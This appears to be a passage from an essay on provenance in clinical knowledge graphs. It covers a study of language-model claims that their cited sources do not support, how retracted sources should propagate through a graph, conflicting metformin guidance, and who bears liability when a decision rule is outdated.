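Each connection in a graph can also have an evidence grade, for example one for randomised trials and another for expert opinion. But a grade describes the source, and a good source may not support the fact attached to it. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) presents a knowledge graph for rare diseases with gold, silver and bronze sources. The researchers took 200 claims that a language model had written from the graph and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the cited papers supported them:

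| Grade of source | Claims checked | Supported by the cited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 7 | 0% |
| Silver | 77 | 36% |
| Bronze | 116 | 67% |
| All | 200 | 53% |

Only two claims contradicted their source. Most of the other unsupported claims cited a paper that neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For example, a claim about the outlook in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, cited a gold source about a muscle disease of the eyes. Gold claims were supported least often, but there were only seven of them and the judge was a language model, though a clinician had independently flagged the Guillain-Barré citation.

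Provenance is most useful when a journal retracts a source, because a program can then find every fact that came from it and every conclusion that depends on those facts, and delete whatever has no other support. Suppose a trial and a review article both support a fact, and the journal retracts the trial. The program keeps the fact because the review still supports it. But if the review relied on the same trial, the program should delete the fact too, and it can only work this out if the graph also records the review's sources. Deleting a fact from the graph doesn't delete it from a language model's parameters, so a system that combines the two may keep repeating it. False statements that someone plants in the medical literature can also enter graphs that programs build automatically.

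Sources can also disagree without any of them being withdrawn. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that under the 2021 equation, the same eGFR corresponds to different true filtration rates in Black and non-Black patients, and that the rush to adopt it prevented debate. For metformin, Inzucchi wanted the label to recommend half the dose at an eGFR between 30 and 45, but the FDA's announcement didn't include this. A program shouldn't average such positions, since nobody proposed a three-quarter dose. It could follow the label by default and mention the lower dose as one expert's practice, citing both sources. Someone still has to decide which source takes priority and record that decision.

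Das writes that updates to the dengue program would need provenance, clinical verification and version control. In the architecture that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues propose, the knowledge component keeps revisions semantically consistent, while people validate new insights. This division of labour is sensible because rules can be consistent without being valid, as the creatinine rules were.

### Who is responsible for a wrong rule

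Suppose that in 2018 a hospital's program still used the old creatinine cutoffs for metformin, although the FDA had corrected its advice two years earlier. The program rules out metformin for a 40-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6, so his doctor prescribes an older drug, and he collapses from low blood sugar. The developer may have failed to update the rule, or the hospital may have failed to install the update. The doctor could have looked up the label, and would have had a reason to if the program's derivation had displayed "source: label before April 2016". Blaming the doctor would be much less fair if it had displayed only the cutoff.

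Whoever can correct the rule for everyone should probably bear the main responsibility. A developer can fix it once, while thousands of doctors would each have to notice the same mistake. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, moves in this direction. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for failing to supply a safety update. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

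A hospital that edits the rules itself takes on part of the developer's role and should expect to share the liability. Responsibility is harder to assign when the rule came from a public knowledge graph, whose builders may never have promised that it was fit for treating patients, or when a language model extracted the rule and nobody checked it. In those cases, the company or hospital that chose to use the rule for patients should be responsible. A practical safeguard is to give every rule a named owner and a review date, and to have the program warn users once that date passes.
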